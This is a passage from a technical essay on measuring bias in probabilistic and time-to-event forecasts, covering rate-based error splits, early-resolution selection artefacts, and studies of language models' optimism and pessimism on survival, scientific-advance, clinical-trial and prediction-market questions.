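| 1.5 and 6 (all too short) | 6.31 | 0.65 | 32% | −5.4 |

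The c-index doesn't change when every half-life is too long or too short by the same factor, because the order of the half-lives stays the same. Its highest possible value here is 0.65, because nothing distinguishes one truce from another.

D-calibration and the signed area have the opposite weakness, because the pool-curve forecaster passes both perfectly despite being wrong about truces and governments at every date. D-calibration detects the shared-rate forecaster's error more easily than the mean bias at a single date does. With 200 conditions, the test would reject calibration about 70% of the time, though a rejection doesn't identify the cause. The mean bias at six months takes about 1,700 questions to distinguish from chance.

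The signed area is even misleading for the shared-rate forecaster, whose score of −2.2 months is the average of +4.3 for truces and −8.7 for governments.

### A split that isolates the rate

Comparing rates within each class of outcome avoids these cancellations. For each class, take

d = ln(forecast rate / true rate)

A positive d means the forecaster expects change too soon. The average of d over the classes is the common rate bias, and the standard deviation of d measures the shared-rate error. As with mean bias and miscalibration, the average squared error is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation.

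The forecaster who assumes six months for everything uses half the true rate for truces and twice the true rate for governments. Its d is −ln 2 for truces and +ln 2 for governments, so the average is zero and the spread is ln 2, or 0.69. This forecaster has no common rate bias, even though its pooled probabilities are too high at six months and too low at twelve, and the mean duration it predicts is too short.

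| Half-lives assumed (truces, governments) | d, truces | d, governments | Common rate bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 7.5 and 7.5 | −0.92 | +0.47 | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 24 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 6 | +0.69 | +0.69 | +0.69 | 0 |
| 1.5 and 24 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Changing the shared half-life from 6 to 7.5 months changes the average but not the spread. No single half-life can reduce the spread, because the forecaster still doesn't distinguish truces from governments.

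The split cannot distinguish the forecaster in the last row, who exaggerates the difference between truces and governments, from one who ignores it, because both have the same average and spread. A regression of the logarithm of the forecast rate on the logarithm of the true rate does distinguish them. Its slope is 0 for a forecaster who uses one rate for everything, 1 for one who gets the differences right, and 2 for the one in the last row. A large spread is evidence of shared-rate error only if the slope is well below 1.

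To calculate d, the evaluator needs both rates. A forecast probability p at horizon t implies a rate of −ln(p)/t, so 0.5 at six months gives 0.116 a month. The true rate is the number of endings divided by the total time the evaluator observed all the conditions, including those that have not ended. If 75 of 100 truces end within six months and the observation time totals 325 truce-months, the rate is 0.231 a month, a half-life of three months.

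The standard error of the logarithm of the true rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of endings. With 75 endings among truces and 29 among governments, chance alone would typically give even a perfect forecaster a spread of about 0.1, so a spread of 0.69 would stand out. With only four endings per class, each value of d would have a standard error of 0.5. The evaluator should also fix the classes and their weights before seeing the results, because the common rate bias depends on both.

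### When the rate is not constant

This split is a proposal, not an established method, and it assumes constant rates. The evaluator can check that assumption by comparing the average rates between successive dates, where the rate from t₁ to t₂ is ln(S(t₁)/S(t₂)) / (t₂ − t₁). If both rates vary but their ratio stays the same, one value of d still describes the error. If the ratio changes, the evaluator should report d for each interval.

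Suppose the evaluator didn't know which conditions were truces and treated the whole pool as one class. Because the pool's equivalent half-life rises from 4.8 to 9 months over the first year, d for the six-month forecaster would rise from −0.22 to +0.41. The evaluator could tell from this change that a single number is misleading, but not what caused the change.

The evaluator can also compare times instead of rates, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the true median time to the forecast median, and doing the same for the time by which a quarter of the conditions have ended. If the rates are constant, both logarithms equal d. Comparing times is more useful for conditions that start out safe and then wear out, provided that enough of them end before the cutoff.

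A monthly rate is a poor description of conditions that tend to end on scheduled dates. For example, the probability that a government remains in office may drop suddenly at a May election. For these conditions, the evaluator should go back to comparing probabilities date by date. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem, because they imply an infinite or zero rate, which makes d infinite. Asking for probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point helps, as does averaging forecasts for similar conditions at the same horizon before converting them to rates.

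### Testing assumed persistence with artificial series

In the laboratory test by Bini and colleagues, each new value in a series is a fraction ρ of the previous value plus random noise:

x_t = ρ x_{t−1} + noise

The fraction ρ is the persistence. After s steps, ρ^s of any shock remains, so the half-life of a shock is 3.1 steps when the persistence is 0.8 and 0.4 steps when it is 0.2. These series fluctuate around an average rather than ending as a ceasefire does, but in both cases the forecaster must judge how quickly the present situation will stop mattering.

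Bini and colleagues used six levels of persistence (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and generated 100 series for each. After forecasting from a chart of the first 40 values, each model saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds in all. The researchers then fitted the line

forecast of x_{t+s} = constant + ρ̂^s × x_t

where ρ̂ is the persistence that the forecasts imply. A forecaster who understands the series has ρ̂ equal to ρ.

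When forecasting one step ahead, the larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were close to the true value at all six levels of persistence. The three smaller models overestimated low persistence more than high persistence, so they treated fast-fading and slow-fading series as more alike than they were. This pattern matches a shared-rate error combined with a common bias towards persistence. However, the overestimate must shrink somewhat at high persistence, because a forecaster has little room to overestimate a value near 1.

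For forecasts five steps ahead, the three larger models also implied too much persistence, again mostly when the true persistence was low. The calculation magnifies small errors here. If the true persistence is 0, the present value should have no effect on the forecast, but a model that carries through just 10% of it gets a ρ̂ of 0.63, the fifth root of 0.1. The forecasts were biased, but the gap between ρ̂ and ρ exaggerates how much this would matter in practice. The larger models' forecasts one step ahead also became more biased when the prompt described the type of process that generated the series.

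Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran a related test on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used the same six persistence levels but supplied numbers instead of charts. The model forecast each value twice, two steps ahead and then one step ahead. They regressed the error of the later forecast (outcome minus forecast) on the revision between the two forecasts. A negative coefficient means that the model overreacts to news. With a coefficient of −0.456, the outcome is on average 4.56 points below the new forecast after an upward revision of 10 points.

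| Version of Qwen3-32B | Coefficient at persistence 0 | Coefficient at persistence 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Told to be a "sophisticated rational investor" | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warned against extrapolating recent trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on correct forecasts | −0.073 | −0.027 |

Prompting barely helped at low persistence. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples removed most of the overreaction, and chance could explain what remained. The test series were new but had the same six persistence levels as the training series, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction would work at other levels.

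This coefficient detects overreaction but doesn't measure how much persistence a forecaster assumes. When the true persistence is 0, a forecaster who assumes 0.1 gets a coefficient of −0.99, while one who assumes 1 gets −0.5 despite a far larger error. A forecaster whose answers scatter randomly around the correct value also gets −0.5 if the scatter is the same in both rounds. The regression that Bini and colleagues used is therefore better suited to finding shared-rate error.

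### A language model's forecasts of cancer survival

Microsoft researchers and clinical collaborators developed Survprompt, a method for getting a decay curve from a language model and comparing it with what happened to real patients. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The model reads a short description of a cancer patient and gives the probability of survival at 21 dates, every six months from zero to ten years. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which the researchers chose from nine models after a trial on separate patients.

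The test patients had lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Of these, 5,010 came from the MSK-CHORD cohort, a public dataset, and 18,208 came from the Providence cohort, a private dataset from a US hospital network. For comparison, the researchers trained random survival forests, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees, on other patients from the same cohort with the same cancer. The forests could therefore learn each cohort's typical survival, while the language model was given no examples.

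The main measure was the average absolute error in expected survival time. Results were close for several groups:

| Patients | GPT-5.6-Sol, error in years | Random survival forest, error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

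The language model was worse than the forest at ranking patients by risk. Its c-index was lower for all five cancers in both cohorts. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, its c-index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the forest, and its integrated Brier score was also worse, even though its duration error was smaller.

The duration errors depend heavily on estimates, because only 35% of the MSK-CHORD prostate patients died during follow-up and the researchers had to impute survival times for the rest. The imputed times could reach 30 years if the training data extended that far, while the language model's curve stopped at 10 years.

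The choice of measure may also have favoured the language model. Its expected survival time was a mean restricted to ten years, and a mean that is too low can have a smaller absolute error than an accurate one. The model's smaller error for prostate cancer fits this explanation, because it consistently underestimated those patients' survival while the forest overestimated it. The same pattern appeared for breast cancer in Providence, the other group for which Zambrano Chaves and colleagues report a smaller error for the language model. They caution that the breast cancer figure is unreliable because so many survival times are imputed.

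The forecasts under-predicted survival by more at longer horizons for nearly all cancers in both cohorts. The average forecast curves stayed close to the observed ones for about three years in MSK-CHORD and five in Providence, then fell below them. Survival is the favourable outcome, so the forecasts were pessimistic. Random variation can't explain this, since repeating the MSK-CHORD forecasts three times changed a patient's expected survival by only about 0.23 years.

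The paper is inconsistent about D-calibration. Its discussion describes the language model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence, but the results section and supplementary table contradict this. According to the table, the model failed the test in all ten groups, with a p-value of 0.01 for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD and below 0.001 for the other nine.

The forests passed in all five MSK-CHORD groups and for pancreatic cancer in Providence. Those groups had 622 to 1,562 patients, while the groups in which the forests failed had 2,354 to 9,280. Sample size may explain some of that pattern, because the test detects smaller faults in larger groups. The language model failed even in the smallest groups, so large samples alone can't explain its failures.

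GPT-5.6-Sol underestimated long-term survival for nearly every cancer, which looks more like a common bias than a shared-rate error. A model that applied similar death rates to every cancer would overestimate survival for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly, and underestimate it for prostate cancer. GPT-5.6-Sol may have underestimated how much the death rate falls among patients who survive the first few years, since its early forecasts were close and a constant rate that was too high would have caused errors from the start. Calculating d for each cancer and interval would test this explanation, but Zambrano Chaves and colleagues don't report death rates by interval.

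## Can the choice of questions make a good forecaster look biased?

Tests of forecasts about world events often include a question only once its answer is known, unlike the Survprompt study, which kept patients who were still alive. Leaving out unresolved questions can make even a perfect forecaster look biased, and so can the way an evaluator sorts the questions afterwards.

### Questions that resolve early

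Suppose an evaluator asks about events that each have a 10% chance of happening in any year until they happen. The deadline is one year away for 1,000 of them and five years away for another 1,000. A forecaster who knows the rate gives each event in the first set a 10% chance and each event in the second set a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance.

After one year, 100 events in each set have happened. All the one-year questions have resolved, but only 100 of the five-year questions have, all of them "yes". The evaluator now has 1,100 answers, of which 18.2% are "yes", while the average forecast for those questions was 12.8%. The forecaster seems to under-predict by 5.4 percentage points, although every probability it gave was correct.

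| Years since the forecasts | Questions resolved | Resolved "yes" | Average forecast | Apparent mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 18.2% | 12.8% | −5.4 points |
| 2 | 1,190 | 24.4% | 14.9% | −9.4 points |
| 3 | 1,271 | 29.2% | 16.6% | −12.6 points |
| 4 | 1,344 | 33.0% | 17.9% | −15.1 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 0 |

The apparent bias grows each year and then disappears when the last deadline passes. If each event is the end of a ceasefire, and the evaluator has labelled the ceasefire continuing as the favourable outcome, the forecaster looks optimistic for four years.

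The choice of questions also distorts scores. After one year, the perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0.114. A rival who gives 10% to the one-year questions and 100% to the five-year questions scores 0.082, which is better. Once every question has resolved, the perfect forecaster scores 0.166 and the rival 0.340.

Counting the open questions as "no" doesn't remove the apparent bias. After one year, only 10% of the 2,000 events have happened, while the average forecast was 25.5%, so the forecaster would now seem to over-predict by 15.5 percentage points.

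Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events with random dates and deadlines and a forecaster who knew each event's exact probability of happening by its deadline. When Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time, the forecasts looked too low at the first nine and were calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed.

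The same effect appears in real data from Metaculus. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after that date, including the Taliban capturing the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these events raised the observed frequency for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. That is about two-thirds of the half-life forecaster's pooled bias at six months, so a few questions can create an apparent bias as large as some real ones.

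Scoring only questions whose deadline has passed, regardless of when they resolved, fixes this problem. In the example, only the 1,000 one-year questions count after the first year, and the forecaster is calibrated on them. Metaculus adjusts for this bias in its public track record.

The drawback is a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake forecasts for California covering the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. Lehmann points out that a fair test of these forecasts has to wait until 2038, unless the evaluator assumes something about how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over 30 years means a 3.8% chance over the first 11. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a probability for each year, as in the scores for whole decay curves.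 In the worked example, the evaluator could then test the 10% forecast for the first year on all 2,000 events.

### When the forecaster knows how the questions were chosen

Early resolution can also reveal answers in a backtest, where an evaluator asks a model to forecast past questions as if from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" couldn't be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

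This selection can therefore make an honest forecaster look worse and an opportunistic one look better. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could already have confirmed any of its possible answers, which amounts to Lehmann's rule.

That rule doesn't help if the questions were written after the fact. Some researchers generate questions from news articles, and newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based dataset by exploiting such shortcuts.

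### Sorting outcomes into fast and slow

An evaluator looking for a shared-rate error has to separate fast outcomes from slow ones. Separating them by what happened makes a forecaster without this error appear to have it.

If 100 truces all have a half-life of three months, a forecaster with this information will correctly predict a mean duration of 4.3 months. Suppose the evaluator then labels the 50 truces that ended first "fast" and the other 50 "slow", and the fast ones lasted 1.3 months on average and the slow ones 7.3. The same forecast will now seem three months too long for the fast truces and three months too short for the slow ones.

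The log rate ratio, d = ln(forecast rate / true rate), is −1.18 for the "fast" truces and +0.53 for the "slow" ones. The spread is 0.85, larger than the 0.69 for the forecaster who actually applied one half-life to both truces and governments. The regression slope that usually confirms a shared-rate error is zero in both cases, so it can't reveal the mistake either.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the same problem in supermarkets, where managers want to know whether sales forecasts are biased for fast-selling or slow-selling products. If they sort products by actual sales, even calibrated forecasts look too low for the best sellers and too high for the worst. For example, a forecast of average sales can't be negative, so every forecast for a product that sold nothing was either zero or too high.

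Tichy's remedy is to group products by predicted sales and compare each group's average outcome with its average forecast. This ordinary calibration check misses errors that cancel between different kinds of question, so the evaluator also needs to group questions into classes such as "truce" and "government". These classes must be based only on what was known when the forecast was made, which rules out "truces that collapsed during an offensive" and "questions that turned out to be surprising".

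Judging only the forecasts that preceded a dramatic event is an extreme case of sorting by outcome. It encourages forecasters to predict disaster, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster uses all the available information correctly, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions.

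| Outcomes included | Average absolute error, correct forecaster | Average absolute error, extremist |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 2.51 |
| Largest 5% | 1.35 | 1.16 |

The extremist does about four times worse than the correct forecaster overall but better on the largest outcomes. The correct forecaster looks too cautious on those outcomes because much of what makes an outcome extreme is unpredictable. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the correct forecast averages only 0.67.

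Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to care most about extremes. For these cases, Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scores weighted to emphasize the extremes. An evaluator who cares mainly about early ceasefire collapses can give early deadlines more weight in the CRPS, but must not give more weight to the ceasefires that collapsed early.

### Comparing horizons on different questions

Evaluators often compare forecasts for the near and distant future, but the near and distant questions may be about different things. The forecaster in the earlier example assumes a six-month half-life for both truces, whose true half-life is three months, and governments, whose true half-life is twelve months. If a test covers truces three months ahead and governments twelve months ahead, the average error is +0.21 at the short horizon and −0.25 at the long one, a swing of 0.46. Most of that swing comes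 from the change of subject. With truces at both horizons, the error would have moved only from +0.21 to +0.19, and with governments at both, from −0.13 to −0.25.

The choice of questions can distort accuracy scores in the same way. Users of PredictionBook, a website where anyone can record predictions, made about 47,500 over 13 years. Predictions made less than a year before the question resolved had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those made more than five years before averaged 0.140 (lower is better). On Metaculus, forecasts with longer horizons were very slightly less accurate, and a comparison between short-range and long-range questions showed no clear difference. Yet on both sites, forecasts on the same question tended to get more accurate as its resolution approached.

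The likely explanation is that PredictionBook's long-range questions were easier, as users gave them more extreme probabilities. If all the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the expected Brier score would have been 0.138 for short-range and 0.118 for long-range. That difference of 0.020 accounts for nearly all of the 0.022 difference in the actual scores. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

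PredictionBook users also seemed to over-predict events more at longer horizons. Based on a fitted line, events they gave a 50% chance happened about 45% of the time when the forecast was made within a year of resolution, and 32% of the time when it was made more than five years before. But these horizons run to the date when the question actually resolved, which depends on the outcome. In the worked example, the 100 five-year questions that resolved in the first year all resolved "yes", so a correct forecast of 41% looks 59 points too low. Of the 656 still open after four years, only 10% resolved "yes", so the same forecast looks 31 points too high. This may explain some of the apparent bias at long horizons on PredictionBook.

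Evaluators should therefore measure the horizon up to the deadline and use the same questions at every horizon. This is already possible for some AI forecasts. ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has questions about whether quantities such as share prices will exceed a reference value on up to eight fixed dates. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), 200 of these questions yielded 591 outcomes, about three dates per question. The remaining dates hadn't arrived, but leaving them out creates no early-resolution bias because each outcome is settled on its fixed date whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The 591 outcomes aren't independent, so evaluators should treat each question as one cluster when calculating standard errors.

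### A real tendency to expect events too early

Choosing the right questions removes all these artefacts, but a genuine bias may remain. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) argues that people have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of events that can happen early.

Their example is a best-of-three match that Alice leads 1–0. Alice can win the series in the second game or the third, but can lose it only in the third. A forecaster receives a reward based on a proper score as soon as the series ends, and cares more about rewards that come sooner. The score after an early win therefore counts for more, and only a "yes" can come early. Let q be the forecaster's true belief that Alice will win, a the chance of a win in the second game, and r the extra weight on the earlier reward. Under the Brier score the best report is

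(q + ar) / (1 + ar)

If the players are evenly matched, q is 0.75 and a is 0.5. With r at 0.2, the best report is 0.77. The distortion can be larger over longer periods. For the five-year questions above, a forecaster who values rewards 10% less for each year of delay does best by reporting 47% when it believes the probability is 41%.

To see whether people behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 Metaculus questions about scheduled events, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline, such as a president dissolving parliament. They left out questions whose deadlines hadn't passed, so early resolution can't explain the results. Their main analysis covers 202 people who had forecast at least 40 events of each kind. It compares each person's forecasts on the two kinds, weighted so that the mix of topics is similar.

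When forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1%. The calibration line had a slope of 1.067 for scheduled events and 0.938 for unscheduled ones. The line for unscheduled events is below perfect calibration everywhere, so those forecasts were too high, by about 4 percentage points at the bottom of the scale and 10 at the top. Across all forecasts, miscalibration added 0.011 to the Brier score for unscheduled events and 0.0023 for scheduled ones.

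The pattern holds whether the analysis uses only each person's first forecast on an event or only their last. Other incentives don't explain it well either. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that Metaculus tournaments encourage people to distort their probabilities to finish in the top few places. But Hoga and Lehmann note that prize money arrives at a fixed time, so it gives no special reason to exaggerate the probability of events that could happen early.

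### Impatience or misjudgement?

Forecasters may instead sincerely believe that things will happen sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their main comparison can't separate impatience from a cognitive bias that affects mostly unscheduled events. They favour impatience because of what happens with complements, which are questions about an event not happening. If only a "no" can come early, an impatient forecaster should give a probability that is too low instead of too high.

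They found 197 questions of this kind, with 28,667 forecasts. Forecasts on these questions were indeed lower, relative to what happened, than forecasts on scheduled events, though the pattern was less clear. Most were about sports and other competitions, where a team can be knocked out long before anyone can win. These questions were therefore not the complements of the original 798, and the difference in subject may explain some of the result.

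Even a perfect set of complements, which can rule out a habit of favouring "yes", can't rule out a mistaken belief about how fast things change. Hoga and Lehmann think it implausible that a cognitive bias would reverse when the question is reversed, but someone who expects ceasefires to collapse sooner than they do will give too high a probability to "ends" and too low a probability to "holds".

The size of the effect is also a reason to doubt that impatience explains all of it. Someone who believes 17.1% gains by reporting 25% only if the score after a "yes" counts about 1.6 times as much as the score after a "no". Half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead, and people would have to be very impatient for reputation points to discount them that steeply over a few months. Misjudgement therefore probably explains at least part of the gap. Hoga and Lehmann, however, suspect that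 their study understates the potential effect, partly because people like to be honest and may not think about when they will be scored.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving two groups the same questions, rewarding one group as soon as each question resolves and the other only at the deadline. The second group should be better calibrated if impatience is the cause, while both groups should be equally wrong if people misjudge the speed of events. Hoga and Lehmann recommend rewarding forecasters at a fixed date anyway, as the best remedy in most fields.

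### Could training give an AI system the same bias?

An AI system could acquire this bias without being impatient. Hoga and Lehmann show that a proper score generally stops rewarding honest forecasts whenever one outcome counts for more than another. To have this effect, training would have to include questions that can resolve early in only one direction and give the early answers extra weight.

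Training on every question that has resolved so far meets both conditions, because open questions have no weight. Suppose a developer has written 1,000 of the five-year questions every year for five years. The oldest set has fully resolved, with 410 "yes" answers and 590 "no". The four newer sets have supplied only early "yes" answers: 344, 271, 190 and 100. Overall, 69% of the training answers are "yes". A model trained on them with the Brier score would learn to answer 69% when the true probability is 41%.

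A weaker version of the bias could arise even if every question were eventually used. If the developer retrains the model every year on all available answers, a question that resolves after one year is used in four rounds of training before a question that runs to its deadline is used in any. Delay does no harm if "yes" and "no" answers are delayed equally, which the developer can ensure by holding back each answer until the question's deadline.

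The model would also have to distinguish questions that can resolve early from those that can't. Phrases such as "before 2030" make this fairly easy. Without this distinction, the excess of "yes" answers would also raise its forecasts for scheduled events.

Developers could test for the effect by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with answers as they arrive and one with answers held until the deadline. They would have to compare the copies on questions whose deadlines had all passed. On a test set built the same way as the flawed training set, 69% of the answers would be "yes", so the biased model would look perfectly calibrated and a model that gave the correct probability of 41% would look 28 points too low.

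## Are AI forecasters optimistic or pessimistic about world events?

Researchers have found optimism in some AI forecasters and pessimism in others, but they don't all define those terms the same way. Some compare forecasts with outcomes, others with human forecasts, and one benchmark compares a model's answers with each other.

### Answers that add up to more than 100

On the OptimismBench benchmark, a model's Skew is the sum of its estimates of success and failure, minus 100. Cho and Koshiyama tested 16 models from eight providers on the 60 scenarios and counted a positive average Skew as optimism. Fourteen models had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7 respectively.

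Unlike the Skew, the separate estimates of P(success) and P(failure) show which outcome a model rates as more likely. Cho and Koshiyama give these estimates for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column averages P(success) and 100 − P(failure) to give a single estimate of the chance of success.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Overall estimate of success |
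|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Gemini Pro 3.1 counts as optimistic and Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic, yet their overall estimates are almost the same. These labels can also mislead on single answers. In a sample response about a student's exam, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The response's Skew is −8, which Cho and Koshiyama call pessimistic, even though it rated passing far more likely than failing.

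Even the overall estimates can't show whether the models are biased, because the scenarios have no real outcomes to compare them with. Cho and Koshiyama also included 15 questions that state the probability, such as a 25% admission rate. Every model repeated the stated figure, which shows that the models can keep two answers consistent when they have a number to copy, but not that their own estimates are unbiased.

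The Skew seems to be a stable property of a model. Its sign stayed the same when the prompt or sampling temperature changed, and it typically varied by 1.5 points between languages, compared with 7.2 points between models. But it depends on what the models are asked to rate. In a pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to ratings of how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, and every model had a positive score, from +16 to +42. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven had negative scores, as low as −69.6. The models rated both opportunities and risks as significant, and most were reluctant to recommend either course.

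Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models, trained only to continue text, with chat versions trained further to follow instructions. With the further training, the Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and in the one Mistral pair, by 2.8. It rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points, and in the one Gemma pair, by 53.5. They conclude that the further training sets the direction of the bias.

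The comparison shows that further training changes the total probability a model assigns. A fall in that total could mean lower estimates of success, of failure or of both. Qwen3-14B became almost perfectly consistent, going from +16.1 to −0.1, while Qwen3-4B became less consistent, going from +0.4 to −15.5. Some of the base models' figures are uncertain because only about 60% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models were readable, and 11% of those from the Mistral base model.

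### Scientific advances and cancer trials

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a firmer test. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, lists of prominent AI papers, and AI leaderboards. They asked six models to predict the month in which each of 2,755 of these advances would become public. For each model, the table includes only advances that became public after its training cutoff. A positive error means the model's date was too late.

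| Model | Training cutoff | Mean error (months) | Median error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | +12.6 | +13.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | +15.7 | +10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | +25.6 | +12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | +4.9 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +35.9 | +26.0 |

In one example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid painkillers would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Wu and colleagues call this tendency to predict advances too late "temporal conservatism". It is pessimistic if earlier advances are better.

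The test included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so even a perfect forecaster's dates would look too late. Suppose that in January 2024 a forecaster considers many possible advances, and that half of those still outstanding appear every two years. The correct median date for each is January 2026. By the end of March 2026, 54% have appeared, after an average of 11.8 months. An evaluator who scores only those will find the forecasts about twelve months too late on average, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's error.

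This selection can't explain all of the results. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o answered the same questions, since both had cutoffs before 2024, and their mean errors differ by 31 months. But Llama 3.3 may not have understood the pace of science better. The models' answers clustered on a few dates, and a model will have a small error if its most frequent dates happen to fall inside the test period. Always guessing the average date of the test advances scored better than every model, but only someone who knew the test period could have made that guess.

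Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of questions before anyone knew the answers. One asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents using a computer, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the six models predicted. This fits the main result, but questions that resolve within weeks are also the most likely to make forecasts look late.

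The direction of the error also depended on the form of the question. Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether particular advances would happen by a deadline, mixing real advances with altered versions that the published work didn't support. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 leaned towards "yes" and most of the others towards "no". GPT-5.4 tended to agree that an advance would happen by a given date, but when it had to name a date itself, it chose dates that were too late.

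Language models have also been too pessimistic about whether cancer trials will be completed. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the registry records of 675 Phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually precede approval of a treatment. All had started after 2015, and 75.4% were completed. Fezzi compared the models with two forecasts based on trials that started earlier.

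| Forecaster | Average forecast of completion | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.658 | −0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.673 | −0.081 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.694 | −0.060 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.714 | −0.040 |
| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 0.807 | +0.053 |
| Completion rate of earlier trials | 0.842 | +0.088 |

Optimism here means expecting a trial to finish, which is not the same as expecting the treatment to work. Sponsors also stop trials because they run out of money or can't recruit patients, and efficacy or futility was given as a reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset.

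The language models and the statistical methods erred in opposite directions because completion was less common among the later trials. Part of that decline may be another effect of early resolution. Fezzi's data exclude trials that are still running, so trials that stop early enter the data sooner than those that run their full course. If most of the remaining trials finish, the older completion rate will turn out to be less optimistic than it looks now, and the language models more pessimistic.

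It's also doubtful that most of these answers were forecasts, because nearly all the trials had ended before the training cutoffs of Claude and GPT-5.5. Given a trial's design without its name, the four models produced its exact registry number in 43 to 69% of cases, so many of the trials must have been in their training data. The models also recalled too many trials as stopped. Of the trials that Claude recalled as terminated, 30% had been completed, and for DeepSeek it was 53%. The pessimism may therefore come partly from errors in recall. Fezzi also tested 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff, but compared the models on AUROC, which doesn't measure the direction of a bias.

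### More news and more "yes"

Small models have the opposite tendency on questions from prediction markets. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved "yes". They tested each model with and without news articles published before the forecast date. A second version of the Qwen system used at most five articles, chosen more strictly, and a prompt that stressed base rates.

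| Model and news | Average forecast | Mean bias | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | +0.18 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
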